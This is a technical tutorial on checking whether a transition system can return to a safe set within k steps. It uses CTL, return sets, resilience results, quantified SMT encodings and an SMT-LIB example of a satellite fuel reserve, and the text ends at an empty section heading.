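# Checking that a system can return to a safe set within k steps, using bounded model checking and SMT solvers

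## Background: recoverability, bounded model checking and SMT solvers

A system is recoverable if, from every state it can reach, at least one sequence of steps leads back to a set of states that its designers consider safe. For example, a warehouse robot that can reach its charging dock from any spot on the floor is recoverable with respect to the dock. If a ramp is added that the robot can roll down but not climb, the robot is no longer recoverable, even if it never takes the ramp. The bounded version, k-step recoverability, requires a way back that takes at most k steps.

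To check recoverability within k steps, engineers describe in logic what the system can do in one step, copy that description for each step, and give the resulting formula to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. This copying comes from bounded model checking, a technique with its roots in hardware verification. SMT solvers suit the job because they handle formulas with numbers as well as true-or-false variables.

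### Transition systems

Model checking automatically checks whether a system has a property that it should have. It works on a mathematical description of the system called a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a set of initial states and a relation T(s, s′) that holds when the system can move from state s to state s′ in one step. *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) also assumes that at least one initial state exists and that every state has a successor. A system that halts satisfies the second assumption if the modeller adds a transition from its final state to itself.

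A path is a sequence of states in which each state follows from the one before by T. A state is reachable if a path of any length leads to it from an initial state. Many combinations of values are unreachable. In an example from Biere and colleagues, two processes compete for one resource, and two bits record which of them has it: 00 for neither, 01 for the first, 10 for the second, and 11 for both. The system starts in 00, can move from there to 01 or 10, and returns from either of those to 00. State 11 has a step out to 00 but no step in, so it is unreachable, and the two processes never use the resource at the same time.

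The safe set S is the set of states to which the system must be able to return. Someone has to choose S, because the transition system does not determine it.

A slightly larger system, with a reserve that repairs use up, will serve as the running example. Its state is a pair (d, r), where d is the distance from the safe set, a whole number from 0 to 3, and r is the amount of reserve left. The system starts at (0, 20), and S contains the states with d = 0. Three actions are possible:

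- Drift raises d by 1, and can happen only while d is below 3.
- Repair lowers d by 1 and r by 1, and can happen only when both are above 0.
- Wait changes nothing, and can always happen.

The system could represent a satellite that drifts from its assigned position and burns fuel to return. Two drifts followed by two repairs give the path (0, 20), (1, 20), (2, 20), (1, 19), (0, 18), where each pair is (d, r). Since d takes 4 values and r takes 21, the system has at most 84 states, few enough to check a solver's results by hand. The rules contain no probabilities and do not specify who or what selects the next action.

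### "Can return" and "will return"

Temporal logic is a notation for claims about paths. The branch of it that suits recoverability is computation tree logic, or CTL, which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced in 1981. Its name reflects the picture behind it: from any state the possible futures fan out like the branches of a tree. In CTL, unbounded recoverability is

AG EF S

In the formula AG EF S, A means "on all paths", G means "at every state along the path", E means "on at least one path", and F means "at some state along the path, now or later". S is true of a state when it belongs to the safe set. Every reachable state lies on some path from the start, so AG means "in every reachable state", and the whole formula means that from every reachable state, at least one path leads to a state in S. A state already in S satisfies EF S with a path of zero steps.

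CTL operators are written as pairs of letters because a choice between "all paths" (A) and "some path" (E) must stand directly in front of each temporal operator, a rule given in *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (Gaudel, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2013). Changing EF to AF in AG EF S gives a different property, AG AF S, which means that the system will return to S from every reachable state, whichever path it takes. In the reserve example, state (1, 20) satisfies EF S, because one repair leads to (0, 19), but it does not satisfy AF S, because the system may wait forever.

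The two processes show the same gap for a whole system. Suppose the safe set is state 01, in which the first process has its turn. Biere and colleagues point out that the first process may never get its turn, since the system can alternate between 00 and 10 forever. But 01 is always reachable, in one step from 00 and two from 10, so the system is recoverable even though it may never recover.

Recoverability is a weak requirement in one way, because it guarantees that a path back to S exists but not that anyone can force the system to take it. From (2, 20), the path back is two repairs in a row. If an operator chooses the repairs and the weather determines the drifts, a drift may come between them, but EF S still counts the path because the rules allow two repairs with no drift between them. The stronger claim, that the operator has a strategy that works in any weather, needs a richer logic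 such as alternating-time temporal logic, an extension of CTL that has operators for it. But recoverability is also a severe requirement, because one reachable state with no path back makes AG EF S false, however unlikely the system is ever to enter that state.

Guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that aim at AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, offers one reason to want recoverability. The approach has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world; a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which provides an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. A specification written as a list of forbidden outcomes omits whatever its writers failed to foresee. With recoverability, the writers instead describe the states the system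 should be able to return to, and any action that makes return impossible is a violation, even if nobody foresaw it. This works only if the world model represents the loss, and whether world models can be that good is disputed. Recoverability doesn't count harm that happens before the return as a violation, so it could only be one clause of a specification. It is only a candidate clause, because the definition of guaranteed safe AI leaves the content of the specification open and includes neither recoverability nor its k-step version.

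### Bounded model checking

Checking AG EF S needs no special technique for a system as small as the reserve example. A program lists the reachable states by searching forward from the start, lists the states that can reach S by searching backward from S, and looks for a state on the first list that is missing from the second. The early CTL algorithms enumerated states in this way, and Gaudel and colleagues report that these algorithms run in time linear in the size of the model and of the formula.

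The number of states in a model can grow exponentially with the number of components in the system. A 64-bit electronic counter needs on the order of 64 components but has 2⁶⁴ states, about 18 billion billion. Researchers call this growth state explosion. The first remedy was to describe sets of states with formulas instead of listing the states. For example, the formula "v₁ or v₂" describes the three states 01, 10 and 11. Model checkers of the 1990s stored such formulas as binary decision diagrams, a compact kind of graph, and could handle systems with 10²⁰ states and more. But the diagrams themselves can grow exponentially, and the checker then runs out of memory.

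Biere and colleagues proposed bounded model checking in 1999 as a way around the diagrams. The user picks a number of steps n, the exploration depth, and looks for an error only within n steps of the start. To do so, the user unrolls the transition relation, which means writing one copy of it for each step:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₙ₋₁, sₙ)

Here I(s₀) means that s₀ is an initial state, and ∧ means "and". Each of s₀ to sₙ is a separate set of variables that describes the system at one moment. A satisfying assignment gives all these variables values that make the formula true, so it describes a path of n steps from an initial state. If p marks the error states, the user adds the condition p(s₀) ∨ p(s₁) ∨ … ∨ p(sₙ), where ∨ means "or". The resulting formula goes to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a formula over true-or-false variables has a satisfying assignment.

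Biere and colleagues work this through on the two processes. They plant a fault in the design, an extra step from 10 to 11, and take 11 as the error. For n = 2 the formula is

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ (p(s₀) ∨ p(s₁) ∨ p(s₂))

and the assignment 00, 10, 11 satisfies it. Read from left to right, the assignment is a step-by-step account of how the error comes about, which is what an engineer needs in order to fix it. For n = 1 the corresponding formula has no satisfying assignment, since a single step from 00 leads only to 01 or 10. A user who had stopped at depth 1 would have passed a faulty design.

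In practice, the user raises n until an error turns up, the formula becomes too hard to solve, or n reaches a depth already known to be sufficient. Biere and colleagues report that, in experiments of the time, the method beat decision diagrams at small depths, typically up to 60 to 80 steps. They present it mainly as a way to find errors, because in most realistic cases it cannot prove that there are none. Solvers have improved since 2003, but a result for depth n still applies only to that depth.

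A check of k-step recoverability has two such limits. If the return bound k is too small, the check raises false alarms about systems that do recover, and if the exploration depth n is too small, it misses real failures to recover.

Recoverability also fits the original method poorly, as the two processes show. Biere and colleagues designed bounded model checking for linear temporal logic (LTL), in which a system satisfies a property when each of its paths, considered separately, satisfies it. A violation of an LTL property is therefore always a single path. For "nothing bad happens", it is a path that ends in a bad state. For "something good eventually happens", it is, in the simplest case, a path that enters a loop without ever reaching the good state.

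No LTL formula can express recoverability. We can show this by deleting the step from 00 to 01 in the two processes without the fault, again with 01 as the safe set. Every path that the reduced system can follow from the start is also a path of the original, so any LTL property that holds for the original also holds for the reduced system. Recoverability holds for the original, which can always reach 01, but not for the reduced system, which never can.

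To show that recoverability fails, we need a path to some state and a proof that no continuation from that state returns to the safe set S. Unrolling can still represent this, but the formula must combine "for all" with "there exists". A single path is enough to show an ordinary error, so searching for one needs only "there exists".

### What SMT adds to SAT

A SAT solver works only with Boolean variables. To encode the reserve example, a modeller needs two bits for d and five for r, since 20 is 10100 in binary. The effect of a repair on the reserve, r′ = r − 1, becomes a set of Boolean conditions relating the five bits of r to the five bits of r′, including the borrows between bits. This translation is mechanical, but the added detail makes a simple rule hard to recognise.

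SMT is short for satisfiability modulo theories. An SMT solver accepts formulas whose basic parts are statements in a background theory, such as integer or real arithmetic, bit-vectors (the fixed-width binary numbers that computers use), or arrays. The modeller can write r′ = r − 1 directly. The variable r does not need a largest value, so the system may have infinitely many states.

A common SMT solver design combines a SAT solver with a specialised procedure for each theory. Suppose a formula contains r′ = r − 1 and r′ > r. The SAT solver treats these as two unrelated Boolean variables and may try making both true. The arithmetic procedure then finds that no numbers satisfy both, and returns a new condition that at least one must be false. The SAT solver tries again with that condition added, and the process repeats until an assignment is consistent with the theories or no assignments remain.

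The satisfying assignment now consists of numbers. The formula for whether the reserve example can be at distance 2 after exactly two steps has six variables, d₀, r₀, d₁, r₁, d₂ and r₂. A solver would return "satisfiable" with the values 0, 20, 1, 20, 2, 20, which is the path of two drifts. For distance 3 after two steps, it would return "unsatisfiable", since no action raises d by more than 1.

A SAT solver will determine whether any propositional formula is satisfiable if it has enough time and memory. SMT solvers accept a richer language, but for some theories, such as integer arithmetic with multiplication between variables, no procedure can decide every formula. An SMT solver may then run forever or return "unknown".

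## Stating the property: a return to the safe set within k steps

### Return sets

To define k-step recoverability exactly, we need the set of all states from which the system can get back to the safe set S in at most k steps. This is the return set Rₖ. We can build the return sets one after another, starting from S:

R₀ = S

Rₖ₊₁ = S ∪ {s : T(s, s′) holds for some s′ in Rₖ}

Here ∪ joins two sets, and T is the transition relation. R₀ is the safe set S, whose states need no steps to return. R₁ contains the safe states and every state with a step into S. R₂ contains the safe states and every state with a step into R₁, and so on.

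Induction on k shows that Rₖ contains exactly the states with a path of at most k steps to S. For k = 0, these are the states in S. A state outside S has a path of at most k + 1 steps to S exactly when one of its successors has a path of at most k steps, which by the induction hypothesis means that the successor is in Rₖ. The definition adds S at every stage, so a state in R₁ also belongs to R₂ and all later sets. Without that addition, Rₖ would contain only the states with a path of exactly k steps to S, and a state one step from S could be in R₁ but missing from R₂.

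In the reserve example, a return from distance d takes d repairs and d units of reserve, so (d, r) is in Rₖ exactly when d ≤ k and d ≤ r. R₁ contains the safe states and the states (1, 1) through (1, 20). R₂ adds the states at distance 2 with at least 2 units of reserve, and R₃ adds those at distance 3 with at least 3 units. Larger values of k add no states, because d cannot exceed 3. State (1, 0), at distance 1 with an empty reserve, is in no return set.

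A system is k-step recoverable if every reachable state lies in Rₖ. If Reach stands for the set of reachable states and ⊆ for "is a subset of", the property is

Reach ⊆ Rₖ

We can also write recoverability in CTL, where EX means "in at least one next state". Two-step recoverability is AG (S ∨ EX S ∨ EX EX S), and each increase of k by one adds a term with one more EX.

### Two resilience problems

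*Resilience of Well-structured Graph Transformation Systems* (Özkan and Würdemann, 2021) defines two problems for a transition system with an initial state and two conditions on states, SAFE and BAD. The explicit resilience problem is to decide, for a given number k, whether the system can get from every reachable BAD state to a SAFE state in at most k steps. The bounded resilience problem is to decide whether any such k exists.

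If BAD means "not SAFE", the explicit problem is the same as k-step recoverability, because all other reachable states are already safe and return in zero steps. If the answer to the bounded problem includes the minimal return bound, k_min, then the answer to the explicit problem is yes when k is at least k_min and no for every smaller k.

Both problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly for every system. Özkan and Würdemann prove this by choosing a SAFE condition that no state satisfies. No BAD state can then recover, so the system is resilient exactly when it never reaches a BAD state. An algorithm for either problem would therefore also decide whether a system can reach a BAD state. No algorithm can do that for all systems with unlimited memory, because such an algorithm could also decide whether any given program halts.

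The difficulty remains even when the safe set has members. For any program, let S contain every state in which the program is still running, and let a halted program stay halted. A program that never halts never leaves S, while one that halts can never return, so the system is k-step recoverable exactly when the program runs forever, for every k.

Restricting the systems can make such problems decidable. Ban Kirigin, Comer and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report*, describe a system as a collection of timestamped facts and a set of rules that replace some facts with others. They report that the verification problems for an earlier version of their definition, without a time bound, are undecidable in general but PSPACE-complete for balanced systems. In a balanced system, no rule changes the number of facts, and the facts have bounded size. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems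 that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the input size.

### How the bounded property relates to the unbounded one

If a system is k-step recoverable for some k, it is recoverable. Every reachable state lies in Rₖ, so a path of at most k steps leads from it to S, and the state satisfies EF S. The system therefore satisfies AG EF S.

The converse depends on the order of "for all" and "there exists". Compare

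- k-step recoverable for some k: ∃k ∀s ∈ Reach: s ∈ Rₖ
- recoverable: ∀s ∈ Reach ∃k: s ∈ Rₖ

where ∃ means "there exists", ∀ means "for all" and ∈ means "in". The upper line requires one number that works for all reachable states, while the lower line lets each state have its own.

In a finite system the two lines are equivalent. If every reachable state can return, each has a shortest return path, and the length of the longest of these finitely many paths is a k that works for every state. We can also get a sufficient k without finding the paths, by counting the reachable states outside S. A shortest path to S has at most that many steps, because only its last state is in S and it never visits a state twice, since cutting out the loop would make it shorter. The reserve example has 63 reachable states outside S, although 3 steps are enough wherever a return is possible.

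In an infinite system the converse can fail. Suppose a counter starts at 0, can always go up by 1, and can go down by 1 whenever it is above 0. Let S contain only the value 0. The counter can return to 0 from any value x in x steps, so the system is recoverable. But for every k the counter can reach k + 1, from which the shortest return takes k + 1 steps, so a check of k-step recoverability over all reachable states will fail for every k.

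Özkan and Würdemann show that both resilience problems are decidable for strongly well-structured transition systems, which can have infinitely many states. In these systems, an ordering ranks some states above others, and a larger state can match any single step of a smaller state in one step. The ordering must also be a well-quasi-order, which means that every infinite sequence of states contains an earlier state that is less than or equal to a later one.

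Suppose S is upward-closed, meaning that any state larger than a safe state is also safe. Then every return set is also upward-closed. Under a well-quasi-order, a growing sequence of upward-closed sets must eventually stop growing, so there is some k after which the return sets no longer change. Any state that can return at all can then return within k steps, and the bounded and unbounded properties agree again. The usual order of the numbers is a suitable ordering for the counter, but the counter's safe set isn't upward-closed, since 0 is safe and 1 is not. If the safe values were 5 and above, every state could return in at most 5 steps.

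Özkan and Würdemann give the example of a supply chain in which a production site feeds a warehouse, which feeds two stores. Nothing limits the number of products. The system is safe when the warehouse and both stores each hold at least one product, so adding stock never makes a safe state unsafe. Customers buy products from the stores, and accidents destroy products in the warehouse. By a simple argument, 17 steps are always enough to restock after a purchase or an accident. Their prototype computes return sets until they cover the states in question, and it gives k_min = 6.

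The algorithm behind their decidability result requires a finite description of the reachable states, given by the smallest states in the upward closure of the reachable set (the reachable states and everything larger). This description can be computed for Petri nets, which are a common model of distributed systems and include the supply chain, but Özkan and Würdemann call it difficult to find for graph transformation systems in general.

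### The two bounds and their errors

A bounded check tests whether Reachₙ ⊆ Rₖ, where Reachₙ is the set of states reachable within the exploration depth n. Raising k makes the check easier to pass because it enlarges Rₖ, and raising n makes it harder because it enlarges Reachₙ.

| | Return bound k | Exploration depth n |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The length of the way back to S | The distance from the start of the states tested |
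| Error if it is too small | False alarm: the check reports a state that can return, but only in more than k steps | Miss: the check never tests a state that cannot return |
| Reserve example | With k = 2, the check reports (3, 20), from which 3 repairs lead back to S | With n = 3, the check never tests (1, 0), from which no path leads back |

With k = 2, the reserve example passes at n = 0, 1 and 2, because the system cannot get further than distance 2 in two steps. At n = 3, the check finds that three drifts in a row lead to (3, 20). This state is outside R₂, so the check reports a failure, although three repairs would bring the system to (0, 17).

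Anyone who reads the result has to know whether k is a deadline or only a limit on the search. If k is a deadline, the report about (3, 20) is correct, because an operator who needs the satellite back in position within two steps cannot get it there from (3, 20). The report is mistaken if k only limits the search.

If k is raised to 3 and n stays at 3, the check passes even though the system is not recoverable. Twenty rounds of drift and repair empty the reserve, and one more drift leaves the system permanently in (1, 0). The check at k = 2 did not find this defect when it reported (3, 20). If repairs used no reserve, every state could return, but the check at k = 2 would still fail at (3, 20), giving a false alarm about the whole system.

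A small n can also let a system pass when k is too small. The unlimited counter passes with n = 10 and k = 10, since it can't get above 10 in ten steps, but fails with n = 11 and the same k. Özkan and Würdemann describe this effect for well-structured systems, where the smallest k that works for the states within n steps of the start rises to k_min as n grows and then stays there. For the counter, which has no k_min, this smallest k equals n and so grows without limit.

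### From which states, and across which states

Plain k-step recoverability requires that every reachable state have a path back to S of at most k steps. It doesn't specify which states the system may cross on the way, whether it must stay in S afterwards, or who chooses the steps. Published definitions of recovery and resilience differ on all of these points, so a system can satisfy one and violate another.

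Some definitions require recovery only after a disturbance. Özkan and Würdemann divide a system's rules into system rules and environment rules, and let BAD contain the states that an environment rule has just produced. Any system that can return within k steps from every error state can also do so after every disturbance, but the reverse is false. In their counterexample, the system can return in one step after each disturbance, but it can also take a different step into a state from which it cannot return.

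A definition that tests only the states directly after a drift would accept a satellite system whose operator reacts to the drift by venting all the fuel, because a repair was still possible before the venting. A definition that covers every reachable state would reject the system. The wider definition is therefore safer for a requirement meant to catch irreversible actions by the system itself.

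Other definitions forbid the system from passing through certain states on its way back. Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Technical-Report*, study vehicles that switch from an unverified controller to a trusted one when risk rises. They sort situations into four levels: safer, safe, unsafe and bad. The trusted controller must return the vehicle to the "safer" level within a time bound, and the vehicle may pass through unsafe situations on the way but not bad ones.

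To add such a rule to the return sets, let B be the set of forbidden states, none of which is in S, and change the definition so that Rₖ₊₁ includes only states outside B. If distance 2 were forbidden in the reserve example, perhaps because another satellite's orbit lies there, (3, 20) could no longer return for any k. Reaching a state in B would now violate the property, because no return set contains that state.

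### Whether the system must stay

A path that enters S for a single step and then leaves counts as a return, but many systems need a stronger requirement. *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that must keep to its lane. Other traffic may sometimes force the car out of the lane, so a rule against ever leaving it is too strict. The car needs to return quickly and then stay in the lane.

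They express this in signal temporal logic (STL), a logic for quantities that vary over time. For a condition φ, such as "the car is in its lane", the requirement is

¬φ U[0, α] G[0, β) φ

Here ¬ means "not", U means "until" and G means "always". The formula requires φ to stay false until some moment at most α time units from now, and then to stay true for β time units from that moment. Chen and colleagues call the first part recoverability and the second durability. If φ is already true, no recovery is needed and only durability matters.

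The "until" matters when a recovery doesn't last. Suppose the car returns to its lane, leaves it again after a moment, and then returns for good, all within α. The weaker formula F[0, α] G[0, β) φ, in which F means "eventually", is true here because of the later return. Chen and colleagues' formula is false because it depends only on the first return. This lets them score each violation with a pair of numbers, the time left before the deadline α and the time by which the recovery outlasts β. A score of (−2, 3) means the system recovered 2 time units too late and then met the condition for 3 units longer than required.

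Requiring the system to stay in control permanently is stricter still. *Formalizing Stability and Resilience Properties* distinguishes two such requirements in TLA+, a specification language. The first is that once the system is in control, it never loses control again, which a tiny random fluctuation could violate. The second allows early losses of control but requires that the system eventually stays in control forever.

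STL formulas describe single recorded or simulated runs, whereas recoverability concerns all possible continuations of a state. We can still add durability to the return sets by replacing S with a smaller set, the safe states from which the system can remain in S for β more steps. In the reserve example, this smaller set equals S because a safe system can wait. If the system had to remain in S on every path, even for one step, no state would qualify, since a drift can happen whenever d = 0.

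The bound on the return can also be in units other than steps. *An STREL-based Formulation of Spatial Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) measures recoverability by distance, with the example of a solar-powered rover that cannot recharge where it starts.

Ban Kirigin and colleagues bound time, which also bounds the number of steps in the systems they study. One rule advances the clock by one unit, and all other rules take no time. If the system always has m facts, the restrictions on its rules limit the number of actions between two ticks, so a plan that takes at most t time units has at most (t + 1)m steps. For example, with 4 facts and a limit of 10 time units, a plan has at most 44 steps.

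### Who chooses the steps

Plain recoverability requires one path back to the safe set, even if that path depends on favourable moves by the environment. In *Resilience of Graph Transformation Systems*, Özkan (2023) distinguishes k-step∃ resilience, where at least one continuation after a disturbance reaches a safe state within k steps, from k-step∀ resilience, where every continuation does.

His example is a traffic network in which a track can become blocked when two vehicles are on it. A state is safe when no track is blocked. If the rules allow only a repair after a blockage, every continuation recovers in one step. If the rules also let vehicles enter, leave and move before the repair, one continuation still recovers in one step, but vehicles could keep entering indefinitely. The system then has k-step∃ resilience for k = 1 but does not have k-step∀ resilience for any k.

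The "every" version implies the "some" version only if the system can always take another step. If a state outside S has no successor, it has no continuations of k steps, so the "every" version is true there even though the system is stuck outside S. Bounded model checking usually assumes that every state has a successor, which rules this case out.

Özkan also defines a version without a numerical bound, in which the system must recover before the next disturbance. This version suits systems whose disturbances arrive at irregular intervals, because no fixed k would match the time available for recovery.

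Often an operator chooses some steps and the environment chooses others. For such systems, Ban Kirigin and colleagues define resilience against a fixed number of disruptions, q. The operator must have a plan that succeeds if nothing goes wrong. For any disruption that could occur during that plan, there must also be a new plan from that point on, able to withstand the remaining q − 1 disruptions. Their example is a researcher travelling to a conference, whose flight may be delayed by 30 minutes and whose main event may move by an hour.

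The whole process must take at most a + b time units. Disruptions can occur only during the first a units, which leaves the last b for recovery. Ban Kirigin and colleagues add this protected period because many systems would fail if an adversary could interfere right up to the deadline.

These alternating choices make the property harder to check. For a class of systems in which only a limited number of rules can apply per time unit, the problem with q disruptions is complete for the complexity class Σᵖ₂q₊₁. Problems in this class can be written as statements with 2q + 1 alternating blocks of "there exists" and "for all", beginning with "there exists". With no disruptions, the statement has the single block "there exists a plan", while one disruption gives it three blocks, "there exists a plan such that for all disruptions there exists a new plan".

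*Resilience of Timed Systems* compares the "some" and "every" versions of the property for timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks, when a system has to recover from a timing deviation. An algorithm can decide the "some" version using an exponential amount of memory, but the "every" version is undecidable.

Checking is easier in finite systems. *Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults* (2012) defines a property called k-resilience, in which k depends on the system's redundancy and is not a number of steps. Checking this property for a state is as hard as finding a path in a graph when k = 0, and as hard as searching an AND-OR graph for any k above 0. In an AND-OR graph, some nodes need only one successor to work and others need all of them to work. Both problems can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states, though state explosion can make that number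 very large.

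## Writing the check as a formula

A bounded check tests whether every state within n steps of the start lies in the return set Rₖ. To give this check to a solver, we write it as one formula containing n copies of the transition rule for the path out, k more for the path back, and a condition that the path back reaches S.

### The way out and the way back

The way out is the same unrolling that finds ordinary errors:

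Out = I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₙ₋₁, sₙ)

The way back starts where the way out ends, at sₙ, and adds k new states, t₁ to tₖ:

Back = T(sₙ, t₁) ∧ T(t₁, t₂) ∧ … ∧ T(tₖ₋₁, tₖ)

The system has returned within k steps if at least one state on the way back is safe. We express this with "or":

Home = S(sₙ) ∨ S(t₁) ∨ … ∨ S(tₖ)

The term S(sₙ) covers a state that is already safe and so returns in zero steps. The whole property is then

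∀s₀, …, sₙ: Out → ∃t₁, …, tₖ: (Back ∧ Home)

which means that for every way out, there exists a way back from its last state.

This formula tests only the last state, sₙ. If the system can wait in every state, one check covers all depths up to n, because a shorter path can be extended with waits. Otherwise, the user has to run a separate check for each depth from 0 to n.

Biere and colleagues use the same pattern to test whether i steps are enough to reach every reachable state. Their formula requires that for every path of i + 1 steps from the start, there exists a path of at most i steps from the start to the same final state. They warn that such formulas are hard to solve for realistic models because "for all" and "there exists" alternate.

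### Why a plain satisfiability query is not enough

The way back depends on where the way out ended, so "there exists" has to come after "for all". If we swapped them, the formula would require a single sequence t₁, …, tₖ that works for every way out. In the reserve example, three steps can lead to (0, 20) or to (3, 20), and no state can be reached from both in one step. The swapped formula would be false, even though the system can return from either state within three steps.

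A plain satisfiability query puts "there exists" in front of every variable. Two such queries look plausible, but neither tests recoverability:

- Out ∧ Back ∧ Home is satisfiable as soon as one way out has a way back. In the reserve example, a system that waits at the start satisfies it, whatever happens on other paths.
- Out ∧ Back ∧ ¬Home is satisfiable as soon as one path stays outside S for k steps. A system that drifts once and then waits satisfies it, although a repair was possible all along. This query tests whether the system *will* return, not whether it can.

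With a fixed list of actions, we could avoid the inner quantifier by writing out every sequence of actions that might lead back. The reserve example has three actions, so three steps allow 27 sequences, but 20 steps allow about 3.5 billion. *Bounded Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (Hsu, Sánchez and Bonakdarpour, 2020) compared this kind of expansion with a solver that handles quantifiers over Boolean variables directly, and found the direct approach more efficient.

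### The negation and the solver's answers

The user sends the solver the negation of the property:

∃s₀, …, sₙ: Out ∧ ∀t₁, …, tₖ: (Back → ¬Home)

This formula is true if the system can reach some state from which every k-step path stays outside S. The negated form is more useful because a solver returns values only for a formula it can satisfy. When the check fails, those values give a stuck state and a path to it, whereas with the original formula the solver would report only "unsatisfiable".

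Negating an ordinary invariant, a condition that should hold in every reachable state, removes every "for all". *Bounded Invariant Checking for Stateflow* (Filipovikj, Ung and colleagues, 2022) checks invariants of industrial control models in this way, and leaves the quantifiers out because a solver looks for values of free variables anyway. The negation of recoverability still contains a "for all", so the solver needs a method for handling quantifiers.

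The closest published form of the negated check comes from Hsu, Sánchez and Bonakdarpour, who study properties that relate several paths of a system. To refute "for every path A there exists a path B such that ψ", they search for a path A such that ψ fails for every path B. Both paths start in an initial state, whereas a path back to the safe set starts at sₙ. They implemented the method for Boolean formulas, and according to *OmegaHyper* (2026), the latest version of their tool HyperQB also has an SMT encoding.

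SMT solvers give one of three answers, which Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli (2026), in *The SMT-LIB Standard*, define for the common input language of these solvers:

- "Satisfiable" (sat): for the negated check, the solver's values describe a path to a state outside Rₖ.
- "Unsatisfiable" (unsat): every state within n steps of the start can return within k steps.
- "Unknown": the search was inconclusive, for example because the solver ran out of time, so the check has neither passed nor failed.

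A solver may also print values after "unknown", but the standard requires these values to satisfy the formula only after "sat". The user can test a printed state by fixing sₙ to its values and having the solver look for a way back with the query Back ∧ Home, which contains only "there exists". If the query is unsatisfiable, the state is outside Rₖ. The user still has to confirm that the printed path to that state follows the rules.

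If k is only a limit on the search, "sat" is weaker evidence than "unsat". The check treats a path that has stayed outside S for k steps as if it never returned. Hsu and colleagues would call this an optimistic reading of the negated formula, because the formula counts as true unless the unrolled steps refute it. They prove that under this reading only "unsat" settles the unbounded question. In one of their examples, a bound of 2 gives an inconclusive "sat", but a bound of 3 gives "unsat", which proves the property. For recoverability, "unsat" settles the question only for the states within n steps.

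### The reserve example in SMT-LIB

The transition rule of the reserve example has one part for each action:

T(d, r, d′, r′) = (d < 3 ∧ d′ = d + 1 ∧ r′ = r) ∨ (d > 0 ∧ r > 0 ∧ d′ = d − 1 ∧ r′ = r − 1) ∨ (d′ = d ∧ r′ = r)

Each part also specifies which variables stay the same. If the drift part left out r′ = r, the solver could give the reserve any value after a drift.

The fragment below encodes the negated check for k = 3. To keep it short, it replaces the way out with a condition on a single state (d, r), where d can be anything from 0 to 3 and r anything from 0 to 20.

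```
(set-option :produce-models true)
(set-logic LIA)
(define-fun step ((d Int) (r Int) (e Int) (q Int)) Bool
  (or (and (< d 3) (= e (+ d 1)) (= q r))              ; drift
      (and (> d 0) (> r 0) (= e (- d 1)) (= q (- r 1))) ; repair
      (and (= e d) (= q r))))                          ; wait
(declare-const d Int)
(declare-const r Int)
(assert (and (<= 0 d 3) (<= 0 r 20)))
(assert (forall ((d1 Int) (r1 Int) (d2 Int) (r2 Int)
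                 (d3 Int) (r3 Int))
  (=> (and (step d r d1 r1) (step d1 r1 d2 r2)
           (step d2 r2 d3 r3))
      (not (or (= d 0) (= d1 0) (= d2 0) (= d3 0))))))
(check-sat)
(get-value (d r))
```

SMT-LIB puts each operator before its arguments, so (< d 3) means d < 3. The operator => means "implies". The command declare-const introduces an unknown, assert adds a condition, and check-sat makes the solver check whether all the conditions can be true together. LIA stands for linear integer arithmetic.

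The right answer is "sat", with one of the six states where d is greater than r: (1, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1), (3, 0), (3, 1) or (3, 2).

To check the states reachable within n steps instead, the user declares a pair of unknowns for each state from s₀ to sₙ, asserts that s₀ is (0, 20), and asserts one copy of the step rule for each move. With k = 3, the check passes for every n up to 38. At n = 39 it fails at (3, 2), which the system reaches by 18 rounds of drift and repair followed by three drifts. The system needs three repairs to return from there, but it has reserve for only two.

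### Three ranges for "for all"

The fragment and the version with a way out test different sets of states. The "for all" can cover the states reachable within n steps, the states that satisfy an inductive invariant, or the states in a region the user names, and this choice determines what a passing check proves.

| States tested | What a pass proves | Is a reported state reachable? |
|---|---|---|
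| Within n steps of the start | Every state within n steps can return within k steps | Yes |
| Satisfying an inductive invariant | Every reachable state, at any depth, can return within k steps | Not necessarily |
| In a stated region | Every state in the region can return within k steps, however the system got there | Not necessarily |

Filipovikj and colleagues show how much the exploration depth can matter, though for an invariant rather than a return to a safe set. They tested the false claim that a stopwatch model's seconds value always stays between 0 and 1. Their tool found no violation at depths of 100, 125, 150 and 175 steps, but found one at 200.

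An inductive invariant removes the exploration depth. If Inv is the proposed invariant, the user makes three checks:

1. Every initial state satisfies Inv.
2. Every step from a state that satisfies Inv leads to a state that satisfies Inv.
3. Every state that satisfies Inv is in Rₖ.

The first two checks establish that Inv covers every reachable state. They need no alternating quantifiers, since a single state or step can refute them. Biere and colleagues describe this kind of inductive proof for ordinary safety properties, and note that finding a suitable invariant usually takes manual work.

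The condition in the fragment, 0 ≤ d ≤ 3 and 0 ≤ r ≤ 20, is an inductive invariant of the reserve example. The system can also reach all six states outside R₃, so any state the solver returns is a real failure. Now suppose that moving away from S is a choice, as it is for a robot leaving its dock, and that the designers allow it only when d < r. The system is then 3-step recoverable, because d can never exceed r. With the old invariant, the check still fails at (1, 0), which the system can no longer reach. Adding d ≤ r to the invariant removes this false alarm, and the check passes.

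The check can use a stated region without proof that the system stays inside it. If the region in the fragment were 0 ≤ d ≤ 3 and 3 ≤ r ≤ 20, the check would pass, because every state in it has enough reserve for three repairs. But a repair at r = 3 takes the system out of the region, and the check does not cover states outside it. The result does apply to any state in the region, even if the system got there in a way the model leaves out. For example, if a leak suddenly drained the reserve to 5, the system could still return within three steps.

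Starting the check from a region can also lead to a result about runs of any length, given a separate argument about how the system enters that region. In *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, Nigam and Talcott (2023) start from every situation at the risk level that makes the vehicle switch to its trusted controller, within stated limits on speed and acceleration. They show that checking one recovery period suffices if the monitor samples often enough that it neither skips that risk level as risk rises nor misses a bad situation between two samples.

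### Naming the recovery controller

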